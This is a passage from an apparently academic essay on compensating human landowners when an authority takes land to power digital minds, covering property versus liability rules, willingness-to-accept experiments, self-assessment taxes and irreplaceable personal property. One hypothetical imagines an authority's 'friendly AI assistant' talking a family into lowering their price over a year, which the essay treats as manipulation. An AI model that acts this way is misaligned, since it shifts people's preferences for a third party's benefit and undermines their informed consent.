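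These premiums depend on the type of property, the owner's history or the purpose of the taking, but not on how much the taker gains. They can be far less than what a willing buyer would pay. Heritage value raises the payment to one and a half times market value, whereas the company that wanted the Huddlestons' land in Kentucky offered eight to ten times market value.

Indian law gives former owners a share of some gains. The preamble to the Parliament of India's *Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement* Act (2013) refers to making affected people "partners in development". Under section 102, if the acquirer transfers the land undeveloped at a higher price, the former owners or their heirs receive 40% of the increase. The section refers to a period of five years from the acquisition and covers only the first sale. If a government acquired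 a field for 100 and soon resold it undeveloped for 10,000, the former owners would receive another 3,960. If the government instead built a computing center on the field and kept it, they would receive nothing under section 102, however much the government gained.

### When the gain is enormous

The difference between a premium and a share grows with the gain to the digital minds. Suppose the family's farm has a market value of $1.5 million, but they would need $10 million to be no worse off. The table gives the total payment under four rules, depending on the most the taker would pay.

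| Most the taker would pay | Market value plus 50% | Full compensation | Full compensation plus 0.1% of the surplus | Equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.25 million | $10 million | $10.01 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion | $2.25 million | $10 million | $10.99 million | $505 million |
| $1 trillion | $2.25 million | $10 million | about $1.01 billion | about $500 billion |

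The fixed premium is the same in every row and never fully compensates this family. The 0.1% share adds only $10,000 in the smallest case but makes the family billionaires in the largest. The minds would give up only a small part of the surplus, but the family's neighbors could reasonably ask why one household should receive a billion dollars for owning the right site. The authority could instead divide the 0.1% among everyone in the region. That would reduce the role of luck, but most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and the family could no longer regard it as the price of their land.

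The table also assumes that the taker has the money. If the minds are extremely happy but earn nothing, the gain in welfare may be vast but leave very little cash to divide. The authority could then offer the family a fraction of the site's power, to use or sell, and run the minds a little less.

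## Consent or a set price: two ways to protect what humans own

A taker might owe the farm family the market price, full compensation or a share of the gains, but in each case someone other than the family decides the amount. Ordinarily, owners name their own price and may refuse every offer. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, called the first arrangement a liability rule and the second a property rule, terms that lawyers and economists still use, and asked when each makes sense.

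### Three kinds of protection

When people's interests conflict, the law has to decide who prevails. For example, it might entitle a factory to make smoke or its neighbor to breathe clean air. It must then choose how to protect that entitlement, and Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways to do so.

- *Property rule:* anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts.
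- *Liability rule:* anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value that a court or other public body sets.
- *Inalienability:* the law forbids a sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

One holding can have all three kinds of protection. In their example, a private buyer needs Taney's consent to acquire his house, the government can take it by eminent domain at a set price, and Taney cannot validly sell it while drunk. Knowing that the family owns the farm therefore doesn't tell us how the law protects it against an authority acting for digital minds. (On Mack's reading, chapter 4 of Nozick's book starts from liability rules and adds property rules because of fear and other complications.)

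Combining the first two kinds of protection with the choice of whom to entitle gives four ways to settle a dispute over pollution.

| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbor entitled to clean air** | Rule 1: the factory must stop unless the neighbor agrees | Rule 2: the factory may pollute if it pays for the damage |
| **Factory entitled to pollute** | Rule 3: the factory may pollute unless the neighbor buys it off | Rule 4: the neighbor may stop the factory by paying for its losses |

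Calabresi and Melamed observed that legal writers had overlooked rule 4. They imagine a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and pollutes a wealthy district. Under rule 4, the homeowners can make the factory switch to better coal but must pay for the switch, so the workers do not bear the cost of cleaner air.

Whom the law entitles would matter greatly for digital minds. If the law gave the farm's power to the minds, the family could keep it only by compensating them. If the minds would gain as much as premise 2 assumes, the family could never afford to cover the minds' loss. If the law entitled the family instead, the authority would have to cover only the family's much smaller loss.

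### The cement plant

*Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York, is a leading case on the choice between these rules. A cement plant near Albany sent dirt, smoke and vibration onto neighboring land. Seven plaintiffs, whose permanent losses the trial court put at a total of $185,000, asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the nuisance. New York courts had long granted injunctions against nuisances that did substantial damage, even when stopping would cost the polluter far more than the neighbors lost. In an earlier case, the same court had reinstated an injunction against a pulp mill worth more than a million dollars, although the farmer downstream had lost little.

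Atlantic Cement had invested more than $45 million in its plant and employed over 300 people. The judges did not want to close it, so they ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbors for all present and future damage. In effect, they moved from rule 1 to rule 2. The payment would also prevent later owners of the land from suing over the same nuisance.

The majority thought this was fair to both sides because it would compensate the neighbors for their whole economic loss. Judge Jasen dissented, saying the court was "licensing a continuing wrong" and removing the company's incentive to clean up. He would have given the company 18 months to end the nuisance. He also argued that a court may substitute payment for consent only when the public benefits, whereas this company was polluting for private gain.

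Digital minds could create a far larger gap between gain and loss than the one that persuaded the majority. Under Jasen's test, the authority would have to show that powering the minds benefits the public, which may depend on whether the minds count as members of the public. Unlike the neighbors in Albany, who kept their land, the family would lose theirs.

### The last owner to agree

The main argument for liability rules concerns projects that need many owners' consent. Suppose a solar plant for digital minds requires 1,000 plots and is useless without all of them. Each owner values their plot at 1, and the completed project is worth 3,000. At a price of 2 per plot, the owners together would gain 1,000, and so would the authority.

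Now suppose 999 owners have agreed to sell for 1 each if the project goes ahead. The authority would pay up to 2,001 for the last plot, so its owner can demand nearly the whole surplus of 2,000. Every owner would therefore like to be the last to sell. If each of them asks for 3.01, the total comes to 3,010 and the project fails, although they would all have been better off selling at 2. If the authority has already paid the 999 owners, it would still be worth paying almost 3,000 for the last plot, which would leave the authority nearly 999 worse off than if it had never begun.

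This is the holdout problem. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate it with a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots into a park. They point out a matching problem among the buyers, some of whom will say they don't care about the park in the hope that others will pay for it. The town can avoid both problems by setting a price for the plots and charging residents a tax.

The holdout argument does not clearly apply to the farm, which has only one owner. A reference text on FindLaw looks to the assembly of large areas of land to justify eminent domain. It rejects the common view that owners' refusal of "reasonable" offers justifies it. People's attachment to their property deserves protection, and property rules exist partly so that owners can turn down deals that would leave them worse off.

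### When the court sets the wrong price

Under a liability rule, a court could let the solar plant go ahead with a payment of 1 to each of the 1,000 owners. But suppose 100 of them are so attached to their plots that they value them at 20. The plots are then worth (900 × 1) + (100 × 20) = 2,900 to their owners. The project is worth 3,000, so it creates a net value of 100, but each attached owner loses 19 after compensation. If 150 owners value their plots at 20, the plots are worth (850 × 1) + (150 × 20) = 3,850, and the taking causes a net loss of 850. The authority pays 1,000 and expects to gain 2,000 in both cases, so it has the same reason to go ahead.

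Calabresi and Melamed accept that courts will make such mistakes. If Taney says his land is worth $12,000 to him after his neighbors sold identical plots for $10,000, nobody can be sure whether he is bluffing or sentimentally attached to it. They use the same uncertainty to explain why the law doesn't simply charge a robber the value of what he took. A robber who is willing to pay an official's estimate may still value the thing less than its owner does. The law therefore adds a penalty, so that people who could bargain have to do so. Likewise, if the authority is willing to pay 1,000, the project is worth at least 1,000 to it, but not necessarily 3,850.

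### Average harm

Later economists argued that courts do not need to know each owner's valuation. *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) concludes that liability rules control some important harms, such as certain kinds of pollution, better than property rules do, even when courts know little about the damage. *Property and Property Rules* (Smith, 2004) explains the reasoning. If damages equal the average harm to people in the victim's position, the taker will go ahead only when its benefit is greater than that average.

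With 100 attached owners, the average value of a plot is 2.9, so the authority would have to pay 2,900 in total and would build. With 150 attached owners, the average is 3.85, so it would have to pay 3,850 and would abandon the project. Average damages therefore produce the efficient decision in both cases. But when the project goes ahead, each attached owner loses 17.1, while each of the other 900 gains 1.9. Premise 3 is false for the owners who cared most about their land, and they lose as much in total as the others gain.

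Smith doubts that courts could find the right averages. If an owner discovers that her field suits a valuable new use, a court will probably still price it as an ordinary field, and a taker who has noticed the same use can have it cheaply. Takers who know more than officials will look for underpriced property, which will give owners less reason to discover new uses for it. Digital takers might be able to study every field in a country before a court had valued one.

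Kaplow and Shavell accept that property rules have advantages for physical possessions. According to Smith, they give two reasons. First, owners and takers often value a possession for the same reasons, so the things takers most want tend to be worth more than average to their owners. Second, after one person takes a possession, someone else can take it again. The farm is a possession, so their case for liability rules in pollution disputes does little to support the authority.

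The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues in *The Clear View of The Cathedral* (1997) that the choice between property rules and liability rules would hardly matter if people could bargain and settle disputes at no cost. In practice, owners can hold out under property rules and be underpaid under liability rules. Epstein thinks underpayment is usually the greater danger because a buyer can normally go to another seller. He would allow liability rules only in emergencies and in bilateral monopolies, where a buyer and a seller can deal only with each other. If a seller values something at 10 and the only possible buyer values it at 1,000, they may waste much of the gain by fighting over it, or fail to agree at all.

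Assuming no other site is suitable, the farm might fall within the second exception. If the family is holding out for more money, Epstein's reasoning supports a set price, because it would allow a sale that both sides want. But if the family would refuse any sum, a set price would force them into a transfer they do not want.

### Taking the same thing again

Epstein also objects that liability rules have no natural stopping point. If B may take A's property by paying a set price, C may take it from B on the same terms, and A may take it back. Smith gives an example in which the set price is $50, A values the thing at $75 and B values it at $60. B takes it even though A values it more, then A takes it back, and the cycle continues.

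Many fast claimants would make this problem worse. A farm cannot change hands every few seconds, because people and equipment have to move, but a right to a share of the electricity supply might be only an entry in a register. Suppose the official price of such a right is 50, a million digital minds each value it at 60, and each transfer costs the taker 1. A mind that takes the right from another expects to gain 9, but the transfer only wastes 1, because both minds value the right equally. Human owners would have little chance to respond at that speed.

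A year before Epstein's article, Ian Ayres and J.M. Balkin argued in *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* that repeated takings can be useful if each one costs more than the last. In Smith's example, B could take the thing for $50 and A could retake it for $55. Taking it again would cost B $60, which is all it is worth to B, so B would stop. The thing ends up with A, who values it most, but A has lost $5 keeping her own property and B has gained $5. Under such a scheme, fast claimants could profit by taking things they did not want from people who would pay to get them back.

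In *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart argue that courts could avoid inefficient takings by adjusting the damages, even when several takings are likely. For example, a court might make a party give up any profit from a retaking. But the court would have to work out what takers expect to pay and gain, which would be difficult if there were a million takers who could change their plans in seconds.

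The same owner can also lose property more than once. If the family uses its payment to buy another farm and the authority takes that too, it has to leave a second home and start again. Insecure property causes other harms besides the lost investment that Michelman described. Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, notes that people spend more on protecting what they have and stop making long-term plans.

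### AI negotiators

Calabresi and Melamed recommended liability rules mainly where negotiation is too expensive, and AI may make negotiation much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the cost of finding trading partners, learning what people want, and writing and enforcing contracts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how such agents could license individual authors' works on tailored terms. If an authority could use these agents to contact 1,000 landowners in an afternoon, it could no longer justify taking their land by saying there were too many people to ask.

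Hylton separates the cost of bringing people together to bargain from the cost of getting them to agree. AI would clearly reduce the first but might reduce the second much less. With 100 attached owners, the authority could pay all 1,000 what their plots are worth to them and still have 100 left. But it would need to know which owners are attached, because the other 900 could also claim to value their plots at 20, which would raise the total to 20,000. An AI agent that served its owner faithfully might make the same false claim more persuasively. Shahidi and colleagues warn that markets full of AI agents may still work badly when some parties know things that others do not.

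*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) identifies a similar limit on bargaining in the labor market. It concludes that even costless negotiation would not stop firms from automating more than is good for them collectively, because each firm would still gain by breaking the agreement.

The authority could offer every owner 2.5, on condition that all of them accept by Friday. An owner who values her plot at 1 should accept if she believes the offer is final, because she would gain nothing by refusing. But if she expects a better offer on Monday, she has a reason to wait. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a related weakness in bargaining between two AI agents. In one scenario, a film studio's agent could build equipment permanently into the studio walls before negotiating. The studio could not recover the money spent, so a partner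 could exploit the sunk cost. Options that the parties could renegotiate did not solve the problem.

The farm family was always easy to reach, so faster communication adds little in their case. AI might help more by finding better terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that bargaining over a single resource is purely competitive, whereas bargaining over several can benefit everyone. The family might refuse to sell the farm but agree to lease its surplus power while still living there. The authority should have to look for arrangements like this before anyone concludes that consent is impossible.

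### Different rules for different holdings

A legal system can also combine the two kinds of protection. Epstein points out that a court can restrict a noisy factory to business hours and make it pay for the remaining disturbance. One possible design for human property would use property rules for homes and the means of subsistence, and liability rules for surplus assets such as land held purely as an investment. Official prices are likely to be least accurate for homes, especially when people see their home as part of who they are.

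Suppose the 100 attached owners live on their plots and the other 900 are investors. The authority could take the investors' plots for 900 in total, leaving it 2,100 to spend on the homes. The residents value their homes at 2,000 in total, so a price of 20.5 each would benefit them and still leave the authority with a gain of 50. If there were 150 residents, the authority would have 2,150 left after paying the 850 investors, but the residents would value their homes at 3,000. The authority could not buy them all, so the wasteful project would not go ahead. The authority should therefore reach agreement with the residents before it takes anyone else's land. Residents could still hold out for more, but the authority would have fewer owners to persuade.

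Liability rules may be unnecessary for many surplus assets. Smith observes that a market price makes damages easier to calculate, but also usually means an ordinary purchase would be cheaper than an official valuation. An authority that wants company shares, for example, can buy them from willing sellers. A set price is most useful when a project must assemble particular pieces of investment property, as the solar plant does.

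The law would also have to define subsistence. If it protected a sum of money, demand from digital minds could raise energy prices until that sum could no longer pay to heat a house. Protecting a quantity of energy, along with food and shelter, would be safer. To prevent repeated takings, the law could let only a public authority use the liability rule, and could apply a property rule to whatever owners bought with their compensation.

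Under this design, the family could refuse to give up their house. The authority would also need their consent to take any of the farm if they needed all of it to support themselves. But if they could live on a few fields and sold the surplus power for extra income, the authority might take the power supply at a set price.

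## Measuring how much is enough

If the authority takes the family's surplus power at a set price, someone has to choose the price. Full compensation depends on how the family ranks outcomes, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Economists have two ways to express a loss in money, and they can give very different figures for the same loss.

### Two measures of the same loss

Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give something up. Willingness to pay is the most they would give to obtain or keep it. Let *u*(*x*, *q*) be a person's own ranking of combinations of money *x* and some good *q*, and suppose a taking would reduce the good to *q*′. Her willingness to pay to prevent the taking, *w*, and her willingness to accept it, *a*, satisfy

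*u*(*x* − *w*, *q*) = *u*(*x*, *q*′)

*u*(*x* + *a*, *q*′) = *u*(*x*, *q*).

The right-hand sides are the benchmarks. Willingness to pay is what she would give to escape an uncompensated loss, so its benchmark is her position after that loss. The benchmark for willingness to accept is her current position. Nozick defines full compensation relative to her position without the taking, so *a* is the smallest payment that fully compensates her.

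Asking the farm family what they would pay to keep the farm treats it as something they still have to buy. Suppose they could raise $1 million from savings and credit, but would need $10 million to be no worse off without the farm. A payment based on willingness to pay could not exceed $1 million. That measure would be appropriate if the law had given the farm's power to the digital minds, because the family would then have to buy it. But when the family owns the farm, the measure ignores the right that the taking infringes.

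*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) describes the difference between willingness to accept and willingness to pay as a difference in who holds the property right. It adds that policy analysts often use willingness to pay to value environmental damage even when people are losing something they already have.

### What the experiments found

Standard economic theory implies that the price people demand to give something up should be close to the price they would pay to get it, when the sums are small compared with their income. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this by giving coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Since chance decided who got a mug, the owners should have liked mugs no more than the others did, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed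 hands. In four rounds of trading, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens with fixed cash values almost exactly as theory predicted, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the gap.

Another of their experiments, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, added a group of "choosers", who could take home either a mug or a sum of money. The median value placed on the mug was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. Sellers, like choosers, would leave with either a mug or cash, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap between the two groups. Kahneman and colleagues attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They use the term "endowment effect" for the higher value that people place on what they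 own.

It is unclear how much of this extra value a taker should pay for. If a seller wants $7 for her mug, $5 does not fully compensate her, judged by how she ranks the mug and the money at the time. But her attachment formed within minutes and might fade as quickly, and she might then rank them as a chooser does. The definition of full compensation does not specify which ranking to use. The later ranking seems acceptable for a mug, but it is less acceptable for a farm, because a family that has stopped minding the loss may only be resigned to it.

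Others doubt that the gap reveals anything about preferences. In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that people misunderstood how experimenters were eliciting their valuations. They combined precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately, including anonymity, training and paid practice, and found no significant gap for mugs. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed the result for mugs but found a persistent gap for the lottery tickets used in the practice rounds. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that they had never claimed to remove every gap and that misunderstandings had contaminated the lottery data.

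Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then tried and failed to replicate the result for mugs. The gap persisted after training, even among people who had made no plainly bad choices during practice. Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?*, reviewed more than 150 studies and concluded that no theory yet deserves to be called the leading one and that the gap is too unstable to support general claims about ownership.

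Why an owner asks for a high price affects how much she should receive. If she asks for more because she is attached to the thing, the excess is a loss, but it is not if she misunderstood the question. Zeiler reviews a theory that people avoid trades they might regret. A forced taking removes the decision, so it may also remove some of the reason for the high price, although being forced may itself be a loss.

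Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review of 45 studies gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. They divided average willingness to accept by average willingness to pay in each experiment. The median ratio was 2.60, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 7.17. The ratio also depended on the type of good.

| Type of good | Mean ratio |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
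| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Timing of a payment or delivery | 1.95 |

Using real money instead of hypothetical questions did not significantly change the ratio. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found a smaller overall ratio of 3.28 and confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market goods. Horowitz and McConnell's review found higher ratios in studies whose methods gave people a reason to answer truthfully, but Tunçel and Hammitt found lower ones. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good.

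These averages can leave out the people who matter most here, those who refuse any sum. Horowitz and McConnell excluded one survey about safety because 81% of its responses were such refusals, and they note that some of the studies they kept had dropped these answers. Some people refuse on principle, whatever the size of the loss. A home also fits none of the five categories neatly because people buy and sell homes but often cannot replace the one they have.

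Full compensation for a farm can't be calculated by multiplying its market price by 2.92, because that ratio compares owners' prices with non-owners' prices, and the market price is neither. An owner who chose not to sell at the market price probably values the land at more than that, but how much more can't be determined from the market price.

Officials also cannot estimate a person's willingness to accept from what that person would pay. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked 4,000 American adults to buy and sell lottery tickets, with real payments for some of their choices. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value and buy one for 68%. Yet 30% asked for less as sellers than they offered as buyers, and the correlation between a person's two figures was about −0.1. People's answers about one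 ticket closely matched their answers about another, so random error doesn't explain the weak correlation. The result may not extend to homes, but it suggests that a fixed multiplier would overpay some owners and underpay others even if it were right on average.

### When the gap is rational

In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991), the economist Michael Hanemann showed that the two figures can differ widely without loss aversion or confusion. The gap depends on how well other goods can replace the one a person loses. It is small if money can buy a near-perfect replacement. Otherwise, willingness to accept may be far higher, because each extra dollar does less to make up for the loss. Unlike willingness to pay, willingness to accept is not limited by what the person has.

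Suppose a woman has 100 units of money *x* and 100 units of some good *q*, such as access to the land around her home, and that her well-being is

*U* = 1/(1/*x* + 1/*q*).

She starts at *U* = 50. If *q* falls to 60 and she receives nothing, *U* falls to 37.5. Paying 40 to keep all of *q* would leave her with *x* = 60 and *q* = 100, which also gives 37.5, so 40 is the most she would pay. To return to 50 after the loss, she needs 1/*x* + 1/60 = 1/50, which gives *x* = 300, or 200 more than she has. The same calculation for other losses gives these figures.

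| *q* falls from 100 to | Most she would pay to prevent it | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 70 | 30 | 75 |
| 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 51 | 49 | 2,450 |
| 50 | 50 | no finite sum |

When *q* is 50, 1/*q* equals 1/50, so 1/*x* would have to be zero. No finite amount of money achieves that, and none can compensate her for a smaller *q* either. If she instead valued the two goods as perfect substitutes, with *U* = *x* + *q*, both measures of a fall in *q* to 60 would be 40.

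An official who used willingness to pay would give her 40 when *q* fell to 60. That would bring her well-being to 42, short of 50. Each further loss also costs more to compensate in full. If the authority took the good 10 units at a time, it would owe her 12.5, then 20.8, then 41.7, then 125. If the farm family's ranking has this shape, the authority could fully compensate them for a few fields at modest cost but not for the whole farm. The family could then consistently refuse to sell the whole farm at any price while being willing to sell part of it.

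Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab found some support for this explanation in *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993). The gap shrank but did not disappear when a substitute was available. Hanemann's result also explains little about the Cornell mugs, since the university bookstore sold them for $6. Poor substitutes and the experience of ownership may both raise an owner's price.

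Whether the required compensation is infinite depends on the mathematical model. *Loss of Substitutability*, a note on the two measures, concludes that imperfect substitutes can make it infinite in the standard model but finite in a model of loss aversion. The example therefore shows that a consistent person can refuse every finite sum for a loss, but it doesn't show which real losses are like that.

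### Gains that could cover losses

Economists often judge a policy by whether its winners could compensate its losers and still be better off. This is called the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. If the authority would pay up to $20 million for the farm and the family needs $10 million to be no worse off, the taking passes, because a payment of $15 million would leave both sides better off. The taking passes even if the authority pays nothing, because the test requires only that such a payment be possible. Michelman calculates efficiency gains with the same comparison of total benefits and losses.

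Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which lowered grain prices at the expense of landlords. He thought whether to compensate the landlords was a political question that economists could not answer as economists. The test therefore does not support premises 3 and 4 of the argument for taking the farm, which require a real payment. A family that receives nothing is $10 million worse off, and the authority's failure to pay is harder to excuse because it could have paid.

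Hicks suggested that if a society keeps adopting policies that pass the test, nearly everyone will probably gain in the long run, since people who lose from one policy will gain from others. This is plausible when gains and losses fall more or less at random, but much less so when human owners lose and digital minds gain each time.

The result can also depend on how the official measures the loser's loss. Suppose the authority would pay 100 for the 40 units of *q* in the example above. The taking fails if the official uses the woman's willingness to accept, which is 200, but passes if the official uses her willingness to pay, which is 40.

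Another problem, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941, is that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose an owner has two fields and the authority has one generator. A project would turn one of the fields into a second generator for the authority. Each side would rather have one field and one generator than two of either. The project passes because the authority could give the owner the new generator, which would leave the owner better off and the authority no worse off than before. Once the project is complete, undoing it passes too. The owner would get the second field back and could give it to the authority, which prefers a field and a generator to two generators. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal does not.

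### Getting owners to name an honest price

An owner who expects payment equal to her stated loss has a reason to exaggerate it. Several methods try to remove that reason.

One way to find out how much compensation an owner needs is to draw the price at random. The owner names the least she would accept, and an official then draws a price. She sells at that price if it is at least as high as her figure, and otherwise keeps her property. Suppose her true figure is 10. If she says 12 and the draw is 11, she misses a sale that would have gained her 1. If she says 8 and the draw is 9, she sells at a loss of 1. She does best by naming her true figure, because her answer affects whether she sells but not the price she receives.

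Kahneman and colleagues used this method in one of their mug experiments, and the median seller still wanted $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25. People do not always respond to the method as theory predicts. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) report in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* that raising the top of the range of possible prices raised people's average willingness to accept, even though the experimenters had fixed what the item was worth to each participant. The method also lets an owner keep her property by naming a very high figure, so an authority determined to take the farm cannot use it.

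If several sites were suitable, the authority could hold an auction in which the owner who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. If three owners needed $3 million, $5 million and $10 million, the first would sell for $5 million. None of them could gain by misstating what they need unless they colluded. An auction would not work for the farm, because no other site is suitable.

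The best-known method for property without rivals is self-assessment. In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that owners declare the value of their own property, pay tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers it. The tax discourages owners from declaring too much, and the risk of a forced sale discourages them from declaring too little. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl later proposed extending this to most private property.

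These pressures balance at only one tax rate. Suppose a house is worth $500,000 to its owner, the tax is 2% a year, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone will buy the house at the price she declares. Declaring another $1,000 would cost her $20 in tax and add $20 to her expected sale proceeds, so she has no reason to misstate the value. If the chance of a sale were 0.5%, the extra $1,000 would add only $5, and she would do better to declare less. If it were 10%, she would do better to declare more. To set the right rate, an official would need to know the chance of a sale for each property, which the owner may know better.

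The farm family would face an extreme form of the problem. If they knew that the authority wanted their site and could pay $1 billion, they would declare a figure close to that, because a year's tax would be small compared with the price. If they expected no buyer, they would have to pay $200,000 a year to protect a farm they value at $10 million. A family that could afford only $30,000 a year would have to declare $1.5 million, and anyone could then take the farm for that sum. The tax makes owners pay every year to keep what they already own, so a poor owner's declared price partly measures her willingness to pay. An owner whom no sum would compensate has no honest figure to declare.

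### When one side is a super-beneficiary

Premise 3 requires a comparison only within the family's own ranking. Premise 2, that the gain to the digital minds is large enough, requires some measure of what the minds gain. Willingness to pay can understate a super-beneficiary's gains, because what a bidder will pay depends on how much else it could do with the money. Suppose $1,000 buys a human one unit of well-being and a digital mind 120 units, and that a supply contract would give either of them 120 units. The human would pay up to $120,000 for the contract. The mind would pay no more than $1,000, because it can get the same benefit elsewhere for that price.

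Great wealth has the opposite effect. A mind that owned a trillion dollars and had run out of good uses for it might bid a billion for a trivial pleasure. The minds in the farm case are in storage and may own nothing, so any bid would come from whoever wanted to run them and would reflect that backer's wealth and motives. The size of the bid would therefore neither establish nor refute premise 2. The authority would need independent evidence about the minds' welfare, although some experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that anyone can compare amounts of welfare at all.

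A very rich buyer also distorts the human side of the measurement. The family has a reason to overstate their price, to get a share of the gain. They might also overstate it without meaning to deceive. Palma and colleagues found that people ask for more when the range of possible prices extends higher, so news that the buyer could pay a billion dollars might raise the family's figure even though their loss had not changed.

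An authority with advanced AI might instead persuade the family to lower their price. People's valuations seem easy to change even without AI. The students at Simon Fraser valued a mug more than twice as much after being handed it. When Chapman and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, about six months apart, the correlations between earlier and later answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Suppose the authority gives the family a friendly AI assistant, and after a year of conversation their price has fallen from $10 million to $2 million. Paying them $2 million would leave them no worse off by their new ranking, so premise 3 would appear to be true. But as with the tranquilizer in Nozick's discussion of fear, the taker would have reduced the complaint by changing the people who might make it.

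The family might have a good reason to accept a lower price. For example, the assistant might have told them about a similar farm nearby that they would like just as much. To distinguish this from manipulation, an independent adviser could record the family's price before the authority has any contact with them and ask them to explain any later change. If they would withdraw the lower price on learning how the assistant had obtained it, the authority should not treat it as full compensation.

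## Losses that no payment replaces

Every method of finding an owner's price assumes that the owner would accept some price, but an owner may refuse every finite sum without being inconsistent. Legal scholars and philosophers have tried to explain what makes a real loss irreplaceable, meaning that neither money nor a substitute restores what the person had reason to value.

### Property and the person

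In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin uses the example of a stolen wedding ring. Insurance money makes up a jeweler's loss, because the jeweler only wanted to sell the ring. But if the ring is stolen from someone who wears it out of love, the price of another does not restore her position, and perhaps no sum would. Radin calls property "personal" when it has become part of how someone constitutes themselves as a continuing person, and "fungible" when the holder wants it only as a means to an end, so anything of equal market value would do as well. The same apartment can be personal to its tenant and fungible to its landlord.

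Radin measures a person's attachment to an object by the pain that losing it would cause and a replacement would not relieve. *Reconstructing the World Trade Center* interprets her two categories, personal and fungible property, as opposite ends of a scale, because possessions affect a person's identity to different degrees. The farm family's surplus power is near the fungible end, and their house is probably near the other.

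Radin bases her idea of personal property on theories of what a person is, including the view that a person is a continuing character with memories and plans. Someone who expresses her generosity by giving away fruit from her orchard can no longer do so once she loses the orchard. Radin does not want personal property to be only property that people strongly prefer to keep. If it were, the law could add up everyone's preferences, and the family's would count for little against those of a million digital minds.

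Some attachments are bad for people, so Radin would deny special status to an attachment when there is an objective moral consensus that being attached to that kind of thing is inconsistent with healthy self-constitution. A shoe fetishist's shoes fail this test, and so does the empire of a capitalist who needs to control vast numbers of things and people to feel complete. These owners keep their ordinary property rights and lose only the extra protection.

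Relying on consensus is risky for owners with unusual ways of life. The test protects attachments that most people find odd unless they agree that those attachments are unhealthy, but opinions about health change. If digital minds outnumbered humans and were included in the consensus, the consensus might be that attachment to any physical place is unhealthy.

Stern (2009) objects in *Residential Protectionism and the Legal Mythology of Home* that legal scholars accepted Radin's view of the home without asking for evidence. She reviewed research in psychology, sociology and demography and found little support for the idea that a home is a special object that constitutes the self. The psychological research suggests that relationships matter much more than possessions, and close-knit neighborhoods with little turnover are uncommon. If she is right, a displaced family that stays together and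 keeps its friends may recover well.

Radin could reply that recovering from a loss does not show that something replaced what was lost. A widow may remarry and be happy without her second husband being a replacement for the first. Radin could also say that Stern's evidence describes typical homes, and that a family that has worked the same land for generations may be an exception. Both replies have some force, but Radin's own test is whether a replacement relieves the pain of the loss, which is partly a question for psychologists. If most people who lose a house feel much the same as before after a few years in another one, she can't assume that houses in general are personal property, and the authority would have to find out what a particular house means to the family living there.

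### Replacing means and displacing ends

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them something different to enjoy, so that they are as well off overall. His example is an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

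Goodin thinks public policy already favors replacing lost means. Monogamous societies, for example, do not let a blind man marry two wives, even if this would make him as happy as he was before. Goodin cites an Oxford study of 18 sources of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost faculties, while the rest replaced income or covered extra expenses. Another possible explanation for the Oxford findings is that officials can verify lost wages much more easily than pain.

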